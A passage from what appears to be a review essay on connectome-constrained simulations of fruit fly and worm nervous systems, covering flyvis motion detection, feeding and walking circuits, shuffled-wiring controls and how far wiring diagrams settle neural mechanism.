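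Another reviewer suggested that a meaningful model might use relatively few neurons, whereas the sphinx used many. The number of neurons used is at best a rough guide, because training can also push a wrong model towards using few.

### What the experiment proves

The sphinx walks like a fly but uses a worm's wiring, so it refutes the rule that a model which walks like a fly must work like one. It would still refute the rule if a control showed that the worm's wiring worked better than a random network. The wiring might then be supplying a useful rhythm or a good mixture of delays, but it would still not be a fly's nervous system.

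The claim that the exercise teaches nothing about either animal is harder to establish, because it depends on what the worm's wiring contributes, which the missing controls would help determine.

The experiment also doesn't show how often wrong models succeed, which determines how much a success should count. Suppose 95% of models with the right mechanism learn to walk realistically, but so do 90% of models with a wrong one. Seeing a model walk would then multiply the odds that its mechanism is right by 95/90, or about 1.06, so it would be very weak evidence. If 80% of right models but only 5% of wrong ones passed a more demanding test, passing it would multiply the odds by 16. The sphinx shows that at least one very wrong model can walk. Training many random networks in the same way would give an estimate of how common such successes are.

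It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss all models that combine a connectome with a body, as one reviewer worried readers would. Brunton and colleagues think such models can become useful if researchers connect the right neurons to the right muscles and sensors, and use the models to make predictions that experiments can test. They also point to connectome-constrained models that have correctly predicted some features of neural activity, such as what visual neurons respond to.

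One reviewer wanted a broader warning, because any flexible model can fit behaviour for the wrong reasons, with or without reinforcement learning. The reviewer also thought the criticism of Eon applied to academic work such as Vaxenburg and colleagues' virtual fly. That team acknowledged that their model has the same limitation. A researcher can use a trained controller to study how a body moves without claiming that the controller works like a nervous system.

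### Flies that play video games

In September 2026, the release of the male fly's connectome led hobbyists to connect it to video games. Software engineer Alex Wormuth used each frame of the shooting game Doom to stimulate the fly's sensory neurons and mapped neural activity to the game's controls. When the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine neurons to help the fly learn. *PC Gamer*, as quoted in Slashdot's *Male Fruit Fly Brain Trained to Play Doom* (2026), reported that the fly was still "not very good" after more than 6,000 rounds. In a similar project with Super Mario 64, Mario jumped around and kept bumping into walls, according to Gizmodo (2026).

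The Beat Saber fly played its one song much better than the Doom fly played Doom. Its developer had used replays of the song and reinforcement learning to teach it where and when to hit, and said that further training would reduce its reliance on external signals. This training may explain the better performance, but the games also differ. None of these demonstrations included the most important test, training the same interface on a shuffled connectome to see whether it plays any worse.

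A simulation's failure is also ambiguous. In *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn't Learn*, Downes (2026) discusses a hobbyist who connected the same connectome to Pong and found that it did not improve. The hobbyist concluded that a wiring diagram "isn't automatically a working circuit" for a task it did not evolve to do. Downes suggests that real fly brains may be unable to learn Pong. Alternatively, a fly might be able to learn it even though the simulation could not, because a connectome does not record the rules for how synapses change with experience.

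## Predicting fly vision from wiring and a task

Unlike the digital sphinx, a model that uses a fly's own wiring lets researchers compare each of its neurons with recordings from the same type of neuron in real flies. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) did this for the circuit that detects motion in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. *FlyHack* (2026) tests how well conclusions drawn from their model, flyvis, hold up, and describes flyvis as the most developed connectome-constrained model of vision.

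Flyvis learns to estimate how things move in a video, rather than to copy recorded behaviour. Biologists think the real circuit performs this task. The experiment therefore tests whether wiring and a task together are enough to work out what each neuron does.

### How a fly detects motion

Each of a fly's eyes has roughly 700 to 900 facets in a hexagonal pattern. Each facet has a column of neurons behind it, and many cell types appear once in every column. Early in this circuit, the signals split into an ON pathway, whose cells respond to brightening, and an OFF pathway, whose cells respond to darkening. The first cells that respond to a particular direction of motion are T4 in the ON pathway and T5 in the OFF pathway. Each has four subtypes, one for each of four directions. T4c, for example, responds most strongly to bright edges that move upwards.

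A change at a single point does not show the direction of motion, so the circuit has to compare neighbouring points at different times. Suppose a bright edge takes one time step to move from one point to the next. T4c receives excitation from the middle point immediately and inhibition from the point above it one step late. An edge moving up reaches the middle point at step 2 and the upper point at step 3, so excitation arrives at step 2, before the inhibition at step 4, and T4c responds. An edge moving down reaches the upper point at step 1 and the middle point at step 2, so excitation and inhibition both arrive at step 2 and cancel out.

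Voltage recordings from real T4 cells support this account. Biologists still disagree about whether the circuit also amplifies motion in the preferred direction.

### Building the model

Flyvis has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, arranged in 721 columns, with about 1.5 million connections. No complete map of this part of the brain existed when the team built Flyvis, so they combined two partial maps containing 1,801 neurons and assumed that every column has the same wiring. In real flies, synapse counts differ by roughly 10% between neighbouring columns.

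The team also made some corrections by hand. According to the supplement to *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, their reconstruction did not fully capture how far one of T5's inputs is offset to one side, so they used the offset that earlier anatomists had reported. Such offsets matter because a cell needs inputs from different places to detect the direction of motion.

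The voltage *V* of each neuron *i* follows a version of the equation for recurrent networks given earlier:

τᵢ d*V*ᵢ/d*t* = −*V*ᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ σᵢⱼ *N*ᵢⱼ *f*(*V*ⱼ) + *r*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

As in other connectome-constrained models, each connection's strength is the product of its synapse count *N*, its sign σ and the strength α of a single synapse. The team inferred most signs from measurements of gene activity, which indicate the transmitter a cell type releases, and guessed a few. The function *f* leaves positive voltages unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The input *e* is the light reaching the eye, which is zero for every cell except the photoreceptors. Many neurons in this part of the brain don't fire spikes, so a smoothly varying voltage is a reasonable simplification.

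Training fits α, the time constant τ and the resting voltage *r*. All neurons of one type share the same τ and *r*, and all connections between the same two types share the same α. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell are therefore twice as strong as five, but five synapses from another type of cell could be stronger or weaker than five from Mi1. The model treats the two ends of one very large neuron as separate types, which brings the total to 65 types. With 604 connections between types, training fits 65 + 65 + 604 = 734 values.

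Lappalainen and colleagues calculated how each assumption reduces the number of values that training has to find:

| Assumption added | Values to find |
|---|---|
| None: any neuron can connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
| Every column has the same wiring, and cells of a type share their properties | 3,046,355 |
| Cells connect only to columns up to five away | 384,605 |
| Only the 604 pairs of types that connect in the fly can do so | 55,185 |
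| Strength is proportional to synapse count | 734 |

The eye's regular structure accounts for much of this reduction, and a referee doubted the method would work as well in less repetitive circuits. In the published *Peer Review File*, the team replied that with a complete connectome, the number of free values depends on the number of cell types, not on their layout. They estimated that a similar model of the whole fly brain would have about 39,000 free values.

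### Training on an animated film

The training videos came from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which the exact movement at every point in every frame is available. Flyvis received 19-frame greyscale clips, each lasting about 0.8 seconds, at the resolution of the fly's eye. A second network, the decoder, used the activity of 34 cell types to estimate the speed and direction of motion at each column. Training adjusted both networks together to reduce the difference between these estimates and the true motion.

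The decoder has 7,427 adjustable values, ten times as many as flyvis itself, so it could in principle do most of the computation, as the sphinx's decoder did. But it receives the neurons' activity at only one moment and has no memory, so it cannot detect motion by comparing two moments. The part with the fly's wiring has to make that comparison. The decoder's adjustable values still determine which cells it uses and how it converts their activity into an output. When the team replaced the activity of one cell type at a time with its average, the error rose most for T4 cells, so the decoder relies mainly on those.

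The team trained 50 models with the same wiring, varying random details of the training such as the order of the clips. None of the training runs used recordings of neural activity. Lappalainen (2024) points out in *How a tiny animal helps us improve brain simulations with AI* that there was therefore no guarantee that any model neuron would behave like its counterpart in a fly.

### Comparing the model with recordings

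The team simulated the flashes and moving edges that experimenters had shown to real flies and compared the responses with results from 26 published studies. To find out whether a cell prefers light or dark, they used the index

(*R*ₒₙ − *R*ₒff) / (*R*ₒₙ + *R*ₒff)

where *R*ₒₙ is the cell's peak response to a bright flash and *R*ₒff its peak response to a dark one. A cell with responses of 3 and 1 would score 0.5, and a negative score would mean that it prefers dark. Experimenters had established the preference of 32 cell types. The median of the ten models with the lowest task error was correct for all 32, and the single best model was correct for 30.

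The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges and T5 cells moving dark ones, and that their main input cells are not selective for direction. Within T4, fast excitation and delayed inhibition from one side produced the direction selectivity, as the voltage recordings suggest. In the models, excitatory connections between T4 cells also strengthened the response to motion across the whole visual field, a role biologists had largely overlooked.

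The match was weaker for T5. In many of the models, T5 cells also responded to moving bright edges, which real T5 cells do not. One referee suggested that the decoder got most of the information it needed from T4, so training did little to correct T5's responses. If so, training on a task constrains the neurons that matter for that task more than it constrains others in the same circuit.

The referees also asked what would happen if the team silenced neurons in the model. Experimenters had already silenced four types of cell that feed into T4 in flies, and the team silenced the same types in the models whose T4c cells preferred the correct direction. As in the flies, T4c stopped responding without Mi1, responded more weakly without Tm3, and responded normally without Mi9. It also kept responding without Mi4, but the response lasted longer in the models than in flies. These results are stronger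 evidence about the mechanism than matching responses alone, although the team had used recordings to choose these models.

Some predictions went beyond published findings. In many of the better models, a cell type called TmY3 detects motion without receiving signals from T4 or T5, which would make it a separate motion detector. The 50 models fell into four groups with different predictions for TmY3, and only one group had the correct light and dark preferences in all the cells that feed into TmY3. In that group, TmY3 responds to bright edges moving backwards or down. The team had no laboratory to test this, but told the referees there were hints in a colleague's unpublished work that TmY3 does respond to motion.

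### What the wiring and the task contribute

Success at the task alone would have been poor evidence that flyvis works like a fly, because an ordinary image-processing network with about 415,000 free parameters and none of the fly's wiring estimated motion considerably better than flyvis did. So to find out why flyvis predicted neural activity, the team removed parts of its wiring or training and checked which predictions still held.

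| What the model predicts | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Whether a cell prefers light or dark | which cell types connect, and the signs of the connections |
| How selective T4 and T5 are for direction | which individual cells connect, and training on motion |
| Which direction each subtype prefers | individual connections, synapse counts, signs, and training on motion |

With the full wiring but random values for everything else, the models still predicted well whether cells prefer light or dark. This makes sense because an inhibitory connection reverses a signal. Photoreceptors respond to light and inhibit the next cells, so those cells respond to darkening. A second inhibitory connection would restore the preference for light. The split between the two pathways therefore depends mostly on the wiring and on whether each connection excites or inhibits.

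But part of that wiring may be unnecessary. *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* (Clark and Fitzgerald, 2024) describes a much smaller model that included only the cells that feed into the motion detectors. When researchers trained it to estimate motion, it also split into ON and OFF channels. It resembled the fly most closely when they added a lot of noise during training.

Predicting direction selectivity required both training and detailed wiring. Models with random values predicted it poorly. So did trained models whose wiring specified only which cell types connect, without the relative positions of individual cells. Merging the four T4 subtypes into one type, and the four T5 subtypes into another, did not worsen the predictions, but reducing all the cell types to excitatory, inhibitory and mixed made the predictions as poor as those of models with random values.

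The choice of task also matters. When the team trained flyvis to reproduce its visual input, which does not require detecting motion, it predicted the neurons' responses no better than a model with random values. Pei, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), in *Task choice influences single-neuron tuning predictions in connectome-constrained modeling*, trained the same kind of model on many visual tasks. The model could learn many of them, but only tasks that involved detecting motion reliably led to the right direction selectivity. The details of the videos mattered less, which suggests that an animated film was an adequate substitute for what a fly sees.

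These controls show that the models need detailed wiring, but not whether it has to be the fly's. One referee asked for a comparison with an artificial network that had similar overall statistics. The team responded by removing information about the real wiring in stages, which is a different test.

### Three kinds of T4c cell

All 50 models had the same connections, synapse counts and signs, and learned the task about equally well. If those constraints determined the mechanism, each neuron should have had the same role in every model. Lappalainen and colleagues checked this by grouping the models according to how each cell type responded to the film clips.

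For T4c, they found three groups. T4c preferred upward motion in the first, as it does in real flies, preferred downward motion in the second, and had no preferred direction in the third. The groups' average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. The error is the average distance between the tips of the predicted and true arrows when both start from the same point.

The two direction-selective groups differed in which of T4c's neighbours responded to light. Mi4 cells inhibit T4c from above, and Mi9 cells inhibit it from below. In real flies, Mi4 responds to brightening and Mi9 to darkening. In the models with the wrong direction, training had swapped these preferences. In the simplified example with three points, the swap has this effect on a bright edge:

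| Source of delayed inhibition | Edge moving up | Edge moving down | T4c prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above (Mi4), as in real flies | excitation at step 2, inhibition at step 4 | both at step 2 | up |
| Below (Mi9) | both at step 2 | excitation at step 2, inhibition at step 4 | down |

The wiring allows both possibilities, and the neurons' unmeasured properties determine which one the circuit uses. The task does little to exclude the wrong one, because a decoder can learn to read T4c activity as a sign of downward motion. The decoder's output can then be almost as accurate, even though the model's cells have different roles from the fly's.

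The group of models with the lowest error had the correct preferred direction for T4c, upward, although the team had not used this preference in training. Models without direction selectivity in T4c did worst because they lacked a useful signal. One plausible reason the upward group beat the downward one is that the number and position of the synapses evolved to work with Mi4 responding to light, so they suit the reversed arrangement slightly less well. Across the 50 models, those with lower task error also tended to predict the direction selectivity of T4, T5 and their inputs more accurately (*r* = 0.60).

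However, the downward group's average error was only 0.019, or 0.4%, higher than the best group's, and even the group with no direction selectivity was only 1.1% worse than the best. Without recordings, a researcher would have little reason to be confident in the best group on the basis of such a small difference. A correlation of 0.60 also means that task error accounts for only about 36% of the variation in how well the models matched the fly.

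The model with the lowest error does not get every cell right. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) reports that none of the released models has the correct direction selectivity in all the T4 and T5 subtypes. In the lowest-error model, T4d responds more strongly to dark edges than to bright ones and is only weakly selective for direction. To get every subtype right in one model, the researchers had to replace T4d's properties and input strengths with those from the second-best model. They knew which model's T4d to use because experimenters had already recorded from the real cell.

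One of the original referees objected that models with the wrong T4c tuning also detect motion, so choosing between models requires recordings or other knowledge. Lappalainen and colleagues agreed that wiring and a task are "unlikely to be able to identify a unique model in general". They argued that narrowing the possibilities to a few is still valuable, because one experiment can then settle several questions. Measuring T4c's preferred direction rules out the two groups of models that get it wrong, and the remaining models also have the correct preferences in Mi4 and Mi9.

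### Two ways to detect a collision

A simpler model of another part of the fly's visual system also arrived at two opposite solutions, and the solution with the lowest error was sometimes the wrong one. A fly has more than 200 LPLC2 neurons, which respond to looming objects and help to trigger its escape jump. Each has four branches that extend outwards, and each branch receives signals about motion in the direction it extends. The cell therefore responds when edges spread out from the centre of its view, as they do when an object comes straight at the fly.

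In *Shallow neural networks trained to detect collisions recover features of visual loom-selective neurons*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) built networks from units that receive the same four kinds of motion signal from a cone 60° wide. They trained the networks to distinguish objects on a collision course from objects that miss, objects that move away, and scenery that rotates around the fly. Training determined how strongly motion at each point excited or inhibited a unit.

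Apart from some runs that learned nothing, training led to two kinds of solution. Outward units respond to motion away from the centre of their view, like real LPLC2 neurons. Inward units respond to motion towards the centre. They can still detect an approaching object because one that approaches from the side enters the unit's view at the edge and spreads towards the middle.

When a network had only one unit, the inward solution was more accurate. An outward unit detects objects approaching within about 30° of its centre, while an inward unit detects those from about 30° to 90°. If objects are equally likely to come from any direction, the number within an angle θ of the centre is proportional to 1 − cos θ, so more than six times as many fall in the inward unit's range as in the outward unit's (0.87 versus 0.13). A researcher who trained a single unit and kept the best solution would wrongly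 conclude that LPLC2 neurons respond to inward motion.

The advantage shrank as Zhou and colleagues added units, because many outward units together can cover every direction. With 32 or more, both solutions were almost perfect. When the team made the task harder by adding a rotating background to some scenes, the outward solution did better. The ranking therefore depended on the number of units and the difficulty of the task, and such differences could also affect a margin as small as the one between the T4c groups.

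Even outward solutions, the right kind, did not always match the neurons fully. The simplest outward units reproduced many recordings from LPLC2 neurons, including how the neurons respond to the size of an approaching object. But in a version with more complicated inhibition, only some outward solutions matched the recordings closely.

### Why sparse wiring may help

Lappalainen and colleagues think flyvis succeeded partly because the fly's wiring is sparse, with each neuron connecting to only a small fraction of the others. A map of a sparse circuit rules out most possible connections, which leaves fewer connection strengths to learn and perhaps fewer ways to perform the task. A model that learns the task is then more likely to use the real mechanism.

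The researchers tested the idea on artificial networks, whose true mechanism they could examine completely. They trained networks with six hidden layers of 128 neurons to recognise handwritten digits, and removed connections to make some networks sparser than others. Two adjacent hidden layers have 16,384 possible connections between them, so training must find about 1,600 strengths there if the network keeps 10% of the connections, and about 13,000 if it keeps 80%. The researchers then copied each network's connections and their signs into a new network, gave it random strengths, and trained it on the same digits.

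If the copy recovers the original mechanism, each of its neurons should respond to the digits like its counterpart in the original. The typical correlation between counterparts was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of the possible connections, but only 0.38 when they had 80%, even though the copy and the original had the same connections and had learned the same task.

A referee questioned what the low correlation means. If two neurons in a layer have the same connections, training can give either one either role. For example, if one neuron in the original network detects loops and another detects straight lines, a copy might have the same detectors in swapped positions. The corresponding neurons would then not match, even though the mechanism was the same. In a sparse network, the two neurons usually have different connections, which prevents the swap. The team replied that connections can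 still identify each neuron unless every neuron connects to every other, and they dropped that case from their results. They also withdrew a claim that networks with different sparsity must compute differently, because they had no proof.

Sparse wiring mattered much less when the copy also had rough information about the strengths. The team gave it each strength with a random error of up to 50% and penalised it for moving far from these values. The correlation was then above 0.9 however many connections the network had. The same referee thought this unsurprising, because the team had almost given the copy the answer. Flyvis falls between the two cases, since synapse counts show the relative strengths of connections between the same two cell types, but not how those strengths compare with connections between other types.

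The copies of the digit networks were also trained on exactly the same task as the originals, an advantage that no model of a fly has. The flyvis team had to choose a task for the fly's circuit, which evolved to do more than detect motion.

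## Simulating the fly's nervous system from its wiring diagram

Some researchers start from a connectome, use standard values for what it leaves out, and ask what behaviour follows, rather than training a model and then studying how it works. Training can compensate for wrong wiring, so a correct prediction from an untrained model is stronger evidence that the wiring is right.

### Predicting which neurons control feeding

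Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built the brain model that Eon Systems later attached to a simulated body. The original version has 127,400 neurons with FlyWire's connections, and every neuron follows the same two equations:

τₘ d*V*/d*t* = *g* − (*V* − *V*₀),  τₛ d*g*/d*t* = −*g*

Here *V* is the neuron's voltage, *V*₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts (mV), and *g* is the input that has recently arrived through its synapses. The time constants τₘ and τₛ are 20 and 5 milliseconds. If *V* reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires a spike and returns to −52 mV. The spike raises *g* in each receiving neuron by 0.275 mV per synapse if the sending neuron is excitatory, and lowers it by the same amount if it is inhibitory. With these values, a single spike has to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron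 fire. Most connections have far fewer synapses, so several spikes must usually arrive close together.

The team fitted only one number, the 0.275 mV, and took the rest from earlier models and recordings. They chose this value so that stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons would activate MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube). That response is therefore not a prediction, but it did depend on the wiring. When the team kept the same value and shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations.

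A better test was to use the model to identify the other neurons that control feeding. The team activated 106 cell types one at a time, in both the model and living flies, and checked which ones triggered proboscis extension.

| | Proboscis extended in flies | No extension in flies |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted none | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 types, or 95%. Always predicting no extension would have been right about 92, but would have missed all 14 types that caused extension. Shiu and colleagues' model identified ten of those 14 and wrongly predicted extension for one other type. Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, 91% agreed with the experiments, or 84% when this screen's results are excluded.

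Some of the confirmed predictions were surprising. Earlier work suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt, but in the model these neurons inhibited MN9. They could not completely cancel its response to strong sugar, as bitter-sensing neurons could. Real flies responded in the same way.

The model also did well on the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antennae make 103 and 78 synapses onto a neuron that triggers grooming. In the model, only the first group strongly excited this neuron, and recordings from flies showed the same, although one would expect both groups to excite it based on the synapse counts alone. Three inhibitory neurons blocked the second group's signal in the model, but the team had not yet tested this explanation in flies.

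Some of the model's failures seem to come from its simplifications. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it. In real flies, activating an inhibitory cell type called Phantom extends the proboscis, perhaps because Phantom silences another inhibitory neuron. In the model that neuron was already silent, so activating Phantom had no effect. The model also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea, which seems to communicate through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model leaves out.

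Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model to get absolute firing rates or precise timing right. Its success is evidence of which neurons carry a signal and whether they promote or suppress a behaviour, but it is little evidence of how each cell works.

### An untrained network in a body

Feeding and grooming are short reactions. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) asked in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* whether an untrained model could also guide a walking fly. They applied Shiu and colleagues' equations and parameters, unchanged, to the BANC map. The network has 172,433 model neurons. Of these, 6,404 represent cells that the map labels as glia or other non-neurons, and they hardly ever fire.

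They first tested 15 pathways with known functions, having written down the pass criteria in advance. As a control, they repeated each test on a shuffled connectome, the null wiring. The shuffle gave each connection a new receiving neuron but kept its sign and synapse count, as well as the number of connections each neuron sends and receives.

Seven pathways passed. For example, the looming-sensitive LPLC2 neurons supply 6.5% of the input to the giant fibre, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump. Activating them made the giant fibre fire 45 times a second with the real wiring and never with the shuffled wiring. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2% of its target's input. The simulated giant fibre could not activate the motor neuron for jumping, because in real flies that step relies on gap junctions, which the map omits. When the team added a strong enough connection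 by hand in their place, the motor neuron fired.

Two of the seven passes, both in steering pathways, are weaker than they look. In a real fly, the descending neuron DNa02 makes the fly turn towards the neuron's own side. In the model, it increased the activity of the leg motor neurons on that side, which the team had decided in advance to count as a pass. But in the simulated body, this makes the legs on that side take larger steps, which turns the fly the other way. The real DNa02 shortens the steps on its own side. A silent network can't reproduce this, because its motor neurons have no activity to reduce.

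To connect the network to the NeuroMechFly body, the team wrote two fixed rules:

1. The input rule converts the odour on each side of the head into firing rates for the smell receptors, and dark shapes in view into firing rates for the looming detectors.
2. The output rule uses the activity of the leg motor neurons to set how large each leg's steps are, and turns the fly by shortening the steps on one side. NeuroMechFly's own walking controller supplies the gait.

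Twenty simulated flies, each with different random input, then searched nine arenas containing walls and a total of 32 odour sources.

| Fly | Average number of sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 (95%) |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.80 (18%) |
| Real wiring without the mushroom body | 3.45 (11%) |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 (7%) |

The flies with the real wiring also used their senses. A fly reached 94% of the sources when the network controlled it, but 2% when the team ignored the network and replayed the fly's recorded leg commands from a rotated starting position. Mineault found that most fly demonstrations on social media with available code lacked this full loop from sensation to movement.

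The experiment has the kind of control that the digital sphinx lacked. Unlike the sphinx's trained decoder, Minnick and colleagues' rules could not adapt to different wiring. The shuffled network mostly failed with the same rules, so the difference in performance must come from the wiring.

Still, the wiring contributes less to the navigation than these scores suggest. The output rule itself compares the odour on the two sides and calculates which way to turn. The network supplies only one number, the valence, which determines whether the fly turns towards or away from the stronger smell, and how sharply. The valence is the activity of the mushroom body's output neurons that promote approach, minus the activity of those that promote avoidance, divided by a constant. It averaged 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with the shuffled wiring.

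A constant can replace the valence. In a smaller arena with three sources, flies with the shuffled network reached 0.1 sources on average, but 2.55 when Minnick and colleagues fixed the valence at 1.44. With the same change, flies without a mushroom body went from reaching none to reaching all three. Even with the real wiring, the mushroom body's output was nearly constant, averaging about 154 spikes per step in every run. A trained interface could probably have learned to amplify the shuffled network's weak signal enough for those flies to find the odours too. The control therefore shows that the real wiring produces a strong approach signal, but most of the navigation comes from the rule. The team acknowledges it has not shown that the connectome computes the turn.

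The mechanism behind the approach signal was also unrealistic. A given odour activated 68% of the model's Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. The most active cells were largely the same for different odours. Once activated, about as many cells kept firing without any odour. The likely cause is a loop of excitatory connections that the model simulates at full strength. This caused no problems in the arenas because they contained only one odour.

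Kenyon cells firing without an odour caused a problem when the team tested learning. The team added a rule that weakens some of these cells' output synapses in response to a punishment signal. After training with the odour and punishment together, none of 20 simulated flies reached the odour source, as if they had learned to avoid the smell. But flies that had received the punishment without the odour avoided it too. The team then cut the output of one class of excitatory neuron to 15% of its original strength, so that few Kenyon cells fired without an odour. Now only the flies that had received the odour and punishment together avoided the source. Because both versions of the model behaved alike after this paired training, the team needed the flies that had received punishment alone to tell that the first version had not linked the odour to the punishment.

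### Training a controller on the connectome

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes FlyGM, a trained controller that uses the FlyWire connectome as its framework. FlyGM keeps the connectome's connections and synapse counts fixed. Training determines a set of properties for each neuron, how neurons combine their inputs, how the body's signals enter the network, and how the output neurons drive the body. FlyWire covers only the brain, so these trained parts also have to do what the nerve cord does in a real fly.

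FlyGM first learned to copy the controllers of Vaxenburg and colleagues' virtual fly, then improved through reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues trained three other networks the same way: a rewired connectome in which each neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections, a completely random network of the same size, and an ordinary layered network with more adjustable values. The table shows the average error in the fly's orientation, in degrees.

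| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning at 4 rad/s | Turning at 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyGM | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Rewired connectome | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random network | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

The real wiring gave the best results in every condition and learned fastest, but the rewired connectome was only about two or three degrees worse on a straight path. In Minnick and colleagues' untrained model, a similar shuffle reduced the success rate from 95% to 18%. The tasks are too different to compare the numbers directly, but we would expect a smaller gap if training compensates for wrong wiring. The digital sphinx's reviewers suggested that harder tasks would be more informative, and the random network's failure at sharp turns supports this.

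Jin and colleagues report that FlyGM still did better than the rewired and random networks when its connections were all equally strong, as theirs were, instead of varying in strength. The layout of the connections must therefore help. That makes the connectome a useful design for a controller, but it doesn't show that FlyGM works like a fly. FlyGM treats glutamate as excitatory, for example, while most fly models treat it as inhibitory. If those models are right, FlyGM walks well with the wrong sign on many of its connections.

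A model from the Janelia Research Campus connects the wiring to the body in more detail. Mason McGill presented it at the 2026 Society for Neuroscience meeting, as 许 (2026) reported in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*. The team linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to their sensory neurons. They combined the wiring with machine learning, extending the approach behind flyvis from vision to movement.

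When the team prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, a group of its descending neurons became active in a pattern similar to the one in living flies. Activating these neurons while the digital fly was walking forward made it turn. The news report gives no measure of how closely the patterns matched and mentions no control with shuffled wiring, so it is unclear how much of the result depends on the connectome.

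### A circuit that generates the walking rhythm

Wiring can also provide evidence on whether real flies walk more like the clock fly or the relay fly. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (2025; final version in *Nature*, October 2026), Pugliese, Chou and colleagues simulated 4,604 neurons that help control a male fly's front legs, without any feedback from the legs.

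Pugliese and colleagues did not know the neurons' thresholds, time constants or other properties, so they drew these at random from realistic ranges and repeated their main simulations with 1,024 different draws. Prinz and colleagues had shown that many combinations of properties can produce the same rhythm. The team looked for results that held for most combinations, because such results depend mainly on the wiring.

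In the simulation, each of 933 excitatory descending neurons received a constant input in turn, and only 37 produced a strong rhythm in the leg motor neurons. One of these was DNg100, which can make even a headless fly walk. None of the model's neurons can generate a rhythm alone, so the rhythm had to come from the connections between them.

To find the source, the team silenced the neurons between DNg100 and the motor neurons one at a time. If the rhythm continued, they removed the neuron permanently; if it stopped, they put the neuron back. In 62% of 1,024 runs, the same three neurons remained, two excitatory (E1 and E2) and one inhibitory (I1). They produce a rhythm in four steps:

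1. DNg100 excites E1, which excites E2.
2. E2 excites I1.
3. After a short delay, I1 inhibits both E1 and E2.
4. I1 loses its own input and falls silent, so E1 can respond to DNg100 again.

The simulations led to two predictions that the team confirmed in flies. The first was that stronger input to DNg100 would speed up the rhythm, and headless flies did step faster when the team used brighter light to activate DNg100. The second was that activating DNb08, another type of descending neuron, would also produce rhythmic leg movements, and it did. Both experiments activated descending neurons, so they support the simulation as a whole more than the specific role of E1, E2 and I1.

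The results were slightly different for a female fly's nerve cord. Most runs ended with E1, E2, a different inhibitory neuron and a third excitatory neuron. The discrepancy may be due to a real difference between the flies, errors in the maps, or the ability of several inhibitory neurons to do the same job.

In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) retested the three-neuron circuit in the published simulator with 32 new sets of neuron properties. The rhythm survived in all of them, and removing any of the three neurons from the reduced circuit destroyed it. But when the team accepted a slightly less regular rhythm, other circuits of about the same size also worked. They also note that the reduced circuit reportedly loses the faster rhythm in response to stronger input, which Pugliese and colleagues confirmed in flies. The smallest circuit that can produce a rhythm is therefore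 not the whole mechanism that controls it. The Transmitter's *Long sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* reports that an independent team has identified another possible rhythm generator in the fly.

These results favour a clock within each leg. But when the team activated DNg100 on both sides, the timing between the left and right legs was inconsistent. Coordinating the legs may require sensory feedback, as in the relay fly, so a real fly could use both mechanisms.

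### Signals outside the worm's wiring

The worm *C. elegans* offers a broader test of how well wiring predicts activity. Biologists have had a map of its nervous system since 1986. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues published an atlas of how signals travel between its neurons. They used light to activate neurons one at a time and recorded the responses of others with calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow. Minnick and colleagues cite the atlas as evidence that signals in the worm differ from what its anatomy predicts.

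Differences between the two studies may explain why wiring predicted activity better in the fly, where 91% of the model's predictions held up, than in the worm. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested feeding and grooming circuits that biologists already understood well, while the worm atlas covered many pairs of neurons regardless of their function. Most worm neurons also do not fire spikes. The model's success in a few fly circuits therefore does not show that wiring would predict activity as well in the rest of the fly's brain.

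Shiu and colleagues attribute the mismatch in the worm to signals that travel outside synapses. A neuron can release neuropeptides that spread through the surrounding tissue and affect cells it has no synapses with. The team expects its own model to do badly in fly circuits that rely heavily on such signals. Fitting the strength of each synapse would not solve this problem, because two neurons with no synapses between them stay unconnected in the model whatever strengths are chosen.

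## How far the wiring settles the mechanism

A model can have a fly's exact wiring and still work differently from a fly, because modellers have to assume or train the properties that a connectome omits. This can happen even in a tiny circuit. Suppose a light sensor excites neurons A and B, and both excite neuron C through equally strong connections, so that C's activity is the sum of theirs. A bright light drives C to an activity of 4. A and B might contribute 3 and 1, 1 and 3, or 2 and 2, depending on their gains (how strongly each responds to its input). All three possibilities fit the wiring and the output. But if a recording shows that A's activity is 3, B's must be 1.

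That deduction works only because the experimenter knows the wiring. If the strengths of the connections to C were unknown too, B could have almost any level of activity, since a strong connection from a less active neuron can affect C as much as a weak connection from a more active one.

### Predicting unrecorded neurons

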